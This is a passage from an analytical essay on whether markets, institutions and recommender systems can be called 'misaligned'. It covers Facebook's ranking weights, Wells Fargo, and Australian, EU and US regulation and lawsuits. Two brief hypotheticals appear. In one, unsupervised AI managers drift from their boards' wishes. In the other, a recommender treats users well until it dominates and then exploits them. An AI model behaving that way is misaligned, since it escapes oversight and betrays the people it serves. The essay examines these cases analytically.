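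The company earns more by going ahead whatever the rival does, so both go ahead and end up worse off than if neither had. Both rows resemble Critch's story, but the losses have different causes.

In the first row, a company that stops its reviews gains 5 from its rival by moving faster and loses 3 because its unsupervised manager drifts from what the board wants. When both companies stop, the gains cancel out and each loses 3. If the managers were aligned in Christiano's sense, they would do what their boards wanted without supervision, and each company would still earn 10. Competition led the boards to stop the reviews, but the loss comes entirely from the managers, which supports Christiano's view.

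In the second row, dumping saves a company 3 and costs each of the two companies 2. Perfectly loyal managers would dump the waste, because doing so raises their own company's profit whatever the other company does. Replacing every manager with a more faithful one wouldn't recover the profit lost when both dump, which supports Critch. Christiano accepts that aligned systems don't automatically bargain well, but he expects them to see the problem and help their owners reach an agreement.

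Critch and Christiano also disagree about how much companies would lose by continuing to care about people. Critch fears that companies whose only aim is growth will win, while Christiano thinks they would win very slowly. In his example, most owners reinvest 99% of what they earn, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on what she values. He estimates that her share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, her share would fall by only about a third. But this calculation uses the same rate of return for all owners. If caring about people also made a company slower at everything it did, as Critch assumes, the loss would be larger.

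A reader who admired Critch's post objected that it assumes companies always adopt the most efficient method, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time. The objection fits what Yudkowsky says about companies. Critch's story requires more intense competition than most industries have had, though software that can copy a successful method quickly might create that competition.

The two cases suggest testing whether the harm blamed on a misaligned market would remain if everyone in the market served their own principal perfectly. If it would, the fault lies in the rules or the prices. If it wouldn't, the managers or software are misaligned, and calling the market misaligned is misleading.

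Wells Fargo mostly fails this test. Managers who served shareholders faithfully would have had little reason to defend accounts that brought in so little money, and the facts the bank admitted don't include pressure from a rival doing the same thing. But the cheating within the branches was fairly agent-agnostic, since it continued while thousands of employees left. It is harder to tell at the top, because one executive led the division from 2007 to 2016 and had run regional banking before that, so nobody can know whether a different person in her position would have kept the quotas.

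### Calling institutions misaligned

Two papers from 2025 extend the word "misaligned" from AI systems to whole institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions needed them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. They argue that if AI takes over these roles, people will lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Losing influence over one institution could also make it harder for people to correct another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers could use their wealth to shape the laws.

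Yudkowsky points out that companies consist of people, but this is a safeguard only as long as it remains true. Investigators, regional executives and ordinary employees at Wells Fargo reported the cheating because they objected to it, and a bank with automated branches would lose those complaints unless someone built a replacement. Automation could also remove the cheating itself, since software might not forge signatures. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but their forecast depends on how completely AI replaces people and on whether governments find other ways to keep institutions responsive.

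*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses AI systems that serve their operators faithfully and still harm people. Vendrov, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on recommenders, also co-wrote this paper. It proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time. Its main example is a recommender. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the software, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market, and each step discards part of what the user wanted.

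Edelman and colleagues propose richer descriptions of value that would distinguish what people care about from habits, fads and addictions, and record the reasons behind a choice. A preference ranking can't do this, because it looks the same whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or under pressure. They acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

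Better descriptions would help where an institution has misunderstood people. They would have helped less at Wells Fargo, where a proposal to stop rewarding unused accounts failed and the division chose not to publish a more accurate metric it already had. The leaders lacked a reason to use what they knew. The same may be true of some platforms. To find out, critics would have to learn whether the operator already has a better measure and, if so, why it doesn't rank by it.

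## Who answers for the mismatch and what to change

Critics can also ask what a feed's operator would do if it could see how glad each user would be to have read each post. If it would change the ranking, the current ranking relies on a poor proxy, and the operator needs better signals. If it would leave the ranking alone, its interests conflict with its users', and more information won't help until someone changes its incentives or the law. If people disagree about what the feed should do, they first need a procedure for settling the disagreement, because even a fully informed operator wouldn't know what to change.

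Many cases are mixed, because a company may give up a little revenue for its users but not a lot. The table gives invented figures for a video app. Each row adds a change to the ones above it.

| Ranking | Videos users are glad they watched, per 100 | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| As it is now | 60 | none |
| Stop counting accidental views as interest | 70 | none |
| Add users' survey answers to the score | 75 | 1% |
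| Stop recommending after an hour | 90 | 10% |

If the company makes the first two changes but refuses the third, users gain 15 of a possible 30 videos. They were missing those 15 because of poor information. They still miss the other 15 because of a conflict of interests, which more surveys would not fix. Someone would have to require the third change or make refusing it cost the company more than 10% of revenue.

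When a company learns about its own faults, critics can look at what it does next. Wells Fargo, for example, did not release its more accurate cross-sell metric, which points to a conflict. This test can mislead when a company refuses a change only because rivals would take its users. Such a company has reason to support a rule that also applies to its rivals, whereas one that simply prefers the revenue has reason to oppose it.

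### Better signals and disputed standards

When the proxy is poor, Partnership on AI recommends surveying users. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts are "worth your time", and YouTube has asked how satisfied they are with its recommendations. The operator can predict the answers for posts that nobody rated and add those predictions to the ranking score.

People don't open an app to fill out surveys, though, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Partnership on AI therefore suggests paying a panel of users to answer regularly, perhaps one question a day. It also suggests scoring whole feeds, because a ranker that scores each item separately may fill the top ten places with stories about the same politician.

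Giving users better controls would help less. Recommender operators told the workshop that only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Even if ten times as many did, most people would still get the operator's default.

When people disagree about the standard itself, more measurement can't settle the dispute, so someone has to decide. The News Quality Initiative, which asked panels of journalists and technologists what news feeds should aim for, found that four outlets supplied 85 of 100 top stories in one feed for Des Moines, Iowa. Its report called for more variety but didn't specify how many outlets would be enough.

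One way around the dispute is to let organizations that people trust, such as the BBC, offer their own feeds or settings, so that people with different standards could use different feeds. This works for disagreements among users, but it doesn't protect people who don't use the service, like the man whom viewers of the murder series harassed. Any procedure that protects them has to include nonusers, as a legislature or a panel of randomly chosen citizens can.

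### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal he gave Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". He cited research that keeping up with people we care about is good for our well-being, while passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but thought that time would be more valuable.

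Engineers had to turn this goal into a score. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, who had obtained internal documents, described the result in The Wall Street Journal in September 2021. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post with ten likes and three long, angry comments scored as much as a post with a hundred likes.

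According to the documents, Facebook's data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new ranking rewarded attacks. One Polish party's staff estimated that the change had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative.

This is one party's estimate of its own behavior, and the party has reason to blame Facebook for its tone. No similar country kept the old ranking, so we have no comparison. But the people who write the posts are in a good position to know why they write them, and an experiment that changes a few thousand users' feeds would miss this effect. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the score rewarded people for being angry.

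The company did change the formula, though slowly. By 2020 it had stopped giving posts about politics and health extra points for predicted long chains of reshares. Staff proposed doing the same for other subjects. According to an internal note about a meeting that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't want to launch it if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. In September 2020 Facebook cut the value of the angry emoji to zero. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post the next year that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were no less active.

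The angry emoji looks like a poor proxy. The company removed the signal, with no apparent downside, after learning that it was bad. But the emoji had counted as much as several likes since 2017, and staff had raised concerns long before the removal.

The reshare proposal is harder to classify. Partnership on AI's account of the research confirms that Facebook had adopted meaningful social interactions as a proxy for well-being. In 2020 the company hesitated to remove a known harm because the proxy might drop. Zuckerberg may have believed that the lost comments would have been good for the people who wrote them. Or the company may have wanted the activity for its own sake, since the documents also show that staff had worried about falling numbers of comments and likes in 2017. Facebook could have asked a sample of commenters whether they were glad they had commented. If most were not and it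 still kept the extra points, that would be good evidence of a conflict of interests.

### Does the word hide the people responsible?

"The algorithm is misaligned" leaves out the people who made the decisions. At Facebook, people proposed thirty points for a comment, approved the figure, and later decided how much to change it. Critics of the phrase object that it makes these decisions sound like events nobody controls. Everyday speech already does something similar. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, Emily Weinstein, who studies young people's use of technology at Harvard, says that teenagers increasingly give "the algorithm" a leading role when they describe their lives online. She wants them to understand the incentives behind the design choices that affect them.

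Describing a structural fault doesn't excuse the people responsible for it. If an inspector reports that a bridge's design can't carry its load, others can use the report to find the faulty drawing and see which engineer signed it. A claim of misalignment can also help assign responsibility if it identifies the measure and the people who set it.

The structural description can even widen responsibility. The well-meaning operator in Kleinberg and colleagues' model doesn't want anyone to stay up late, so someone looking only for bad motives will find nobody to blame. Once we see that the measure is faulty, we can ask why the operator never checked whether long sessions left people happier.

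I think the objection is right about the bare sentence and the reply is right about what people can add to it. Responsibility also changes over time, which people leave out when they say only that "the algorithm is misaligned." The people who chose Facebook's weights in 2018 could say they hadn't foreseen what political parties would do, but whoever kept the weights after reading the data scientists' warnings could not.

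Operators often point out that people can adjust their feeds, which can also shift responsibility to users. Weinstein argues that young people can't carry that responsibility alone when designs exploit their psychological vulnerabilities.

### Australia's opt-out

On September 8, 2026, the Australian government published a draft law that would let people switch off recommendation algorithms. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained it by saying, "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them" (The Straits Times, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*).

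Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on November 25. The Senate vote was 36 to 23 (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*). The law takes effect after 12 months and will let Australians over 16 choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow (Khaama Press, *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*).

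The opt-out doesn't change the objective for users who don't take it. It helps most when users know what they want and the operator won't provide it, but few may use it. EU law already requires large platforms to offer a feed without personalized recommendations, and an official said only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report on the EU's case against TikTok.

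That figure doesn't show that the other 99.8% prefer recommendations. Analysts told The Straits Times that platforms had made the European option hard to find, and people tend to keep default settings. Most of the experts it consulted would have preferred recommendations to be off by default. Australia's draft rules required a pop-up asking users to choose. If the final rules keep it, users' choices will be better evidence of what people want than the European figure, especially if regulators also ask users a few months later whether they are satisfied.

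The rest of the law deals with the company's incentives. Goel (2026) reports in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* that platforms must assess the risks of how their services are designed and operated at least once a year, and notify the regulator before making major changes that could create new risks. Fines can reach 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater, and users can sue. Under this approach, the fault lies in an unsafe product. The communications minister, Anika Wells, compared the duty to safety standards for cars, toys and food, according to Biometric Update's *Australia shifts online safety debate from age checks to platform accountability*.

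A product can be unsafe even if nobody meant it to be, so the regulator doesn't have to prove a motive. But people agree much more about what a car's brakes should do than about what a feed should do. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports that an opposition senator, Sarah Henderson, called the law vague and said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". Parliament has left the regulator and the courts to settle part of the dispute over the standard.

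### Addictive design and rabbit holes in Europe

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, treats the fault as a risk that the company failed to assess and reduce. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's design breaks the act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that endless scrolling pushes people into "autopilot mode", which is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self. The fault here is in how the app presents videos, so a better ranking formula might not fix it. In July the Commission made a similar provisional finding about Facebook and Instagram, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

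On November 6 the Commission addressed TikTok's ranking. The fullest account, *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* from Czech public television's ČT24, describes how the feed leads users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, for example about sadness or body image. The Commission found that pressing "not interested" may not change what users see, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long they watch.

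For example, suppose a recommender scores each video by adding one point per second of expected viewing and subtracting 200 points times the probability that the user rejects it. A sad video that she is expected to watch for 40 seconds, with a 10% chance that she presses "not interested", scores 40 − 20 = 20. A cooking video that she is expected to watch for 15 seconds, with no chance of rejection, scores 15. The sad video can therefore still appear first even if she keeps asking for fewer sad videos.

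The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicit wishes and stop using viewing time to recommend videos. Of the legal complaints, this one comes closest to a claim of objective mismatch, because the Commission identifies the proxy, the better signal and the people who lose out. But if only one or two percent of users press buttons, TikTok would have to rank videos for most people by something else, and likes and shares can also be impulsive. Dropping viewing time would work better if TikTok also surveyed users.

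TikTok denies the findings. It can still defend itself or offer changes, and the Commission has not fined it under the act. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. An official said the investigation focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. Judging TikTok by its effects on mental health also avoids the harder argument about which political videos people ought to see.

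### Trials in the United States

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the lawsuits usually concern product design, as UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health* points out. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care and doesn't require intent to harm. But according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury also decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. That finding is closer to saying that Meta would have kept the design even with full information.

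Both companies appealed in July, YouTube a few days after Meta, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A second trial would have tested two teenagers' claims that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling caused compulsive habits, but all four companies they sued settled. Meta settled in October, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and Snap settled on November 2, during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. So the only verdict from the Los Angeles trials is under appeal, and the settlements don't establish who was right.

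Meta reached the largest settlement in August, with nearly all the states. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts it at $17.1 billion, while other reports say up to $18 billion. Meta also agreed to limit how long young people can scroll and to stop them from switching off certain safety settings without a parent's consent, according to Business Standard's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026).

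These limits may matter more than the money. A payment for past conduct leaves the next hour of a teenager's viewing just as profitable, whereas a limit on scrolling removes that hour. The company in the invented table refused to make this kind of change on its own. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, adds that Meta doesn't have to pay $5.3 billion of the total unless TikTok and YouTube make similar agreements. If so, Meta may have worried about bearing costs that its rivals escape, which would suggest that part of the problem lies in the market.

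### Manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would instead describe the fault as manipulation, which he told the Harvard Gazette is influence that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He wants a legal right not to be manipulated. He likes recommendation algorithms when they tell him about a new book on behavioral economics, but objects when they exploit people's lack of information or their weaknesses, such as a focus on the short term.

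This description fits the conflict between the two selves better than "unsafe product" does, because it explains what is wrong with a feed that keeps someone watching against her own judgment even if she suffers no measurable harm. A rule based on it would be hard to enforce, because a court would have to distinguish a video that exploits a weakness from one that is just very good, and the viewing records for both look the same.

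None of these legal approaches depends on the word "misaligned". A regulator or court has to show that a particular company failed in a duty, and a mismatch between a score and someone's wishes doesn't show that by itself. The law therefore identifies a party that has to answer for the mismatch, which a complaint about an algorithm alone doesn't do.

### Could competition do the job?

If users could easily switch to a better recommender, operators might have to serve them even without regulation. Carvalho tested this in a simulation where each user either cooperates with their contacts or cheats them. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Users tend to copy contacts who are doing better, and when a contact cheats them, they may ask a recommender for a new contact.

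Carvalho measures engagement by the number of requests for introductions, and the good of society by the share of users who cooperate. The two can conflict, because a recommender that introduces people to cheats gives them a reason to ask for another introduction. He trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, and those rewarded for requests generally led to less cooperation than those rewarded for cooperation, although one recommender rewarded for requests did fairly well in a network of 30 people.

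He then let recommenders compete in a network of 1,000 users, who could switch to the recommender of a neighbor doing better than they were. In the table's default, users have no recommender and replace a bad contact with one of that contact's own contacts. Challengers started with 10% of the users in total, whether there was one challenger or several.

| Recommenders in the network | Users cooperating at the end |
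|---|---|
| Default only | 0% |
| Engagement recommender only | 6% |
| Default, challenged by engagement recommender | 0% |
| Default, challenged by aligned recommender | 36% |
| Default, challenged by several kinds at once | 43% |
| Engagement recommender, challenged by aligned one | 47% |
| Aligned recommender only | 52% |

Competition helped a great deal when one of the competitors was aligned. The aligned recommender took over more than half of a network that the engagement recommender had dominated. Competition didn't help when the only challenger optimized for engagement, and it never did better than the aligned recommender alone. So the simulation supports making it easier for aligned recommenders to enter more than it supports competition in general.

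Users in the model can also see when a neighbor is better off, and they switch for that reason. Someone choosing between two real video apps can see which is more entertaining, but may never learn which leaves people better rested. If people switched to whatever was hardest to put down, competition could have the opposite effect, as critics of today's market fear.

The competitors were simple too, because Carvalho couldn't train recommenders on a network that large and used fixed rules instead. The aligned one suggested random cooperators, and the engagement one suggested random users. In earlier runs, a rule that always suggested cheats had produced more requests than random suggestions did, so the test may have been easy on the engagement recommender. Carvalho suspects that a recommender trained under competition might treat people well until it dominated and then exploit them. He presents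 the simulation mainly as a demonstration of a method. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), which also relies heavily on simulations, warns that success in one doesn't show that a recommender would do well with real people.
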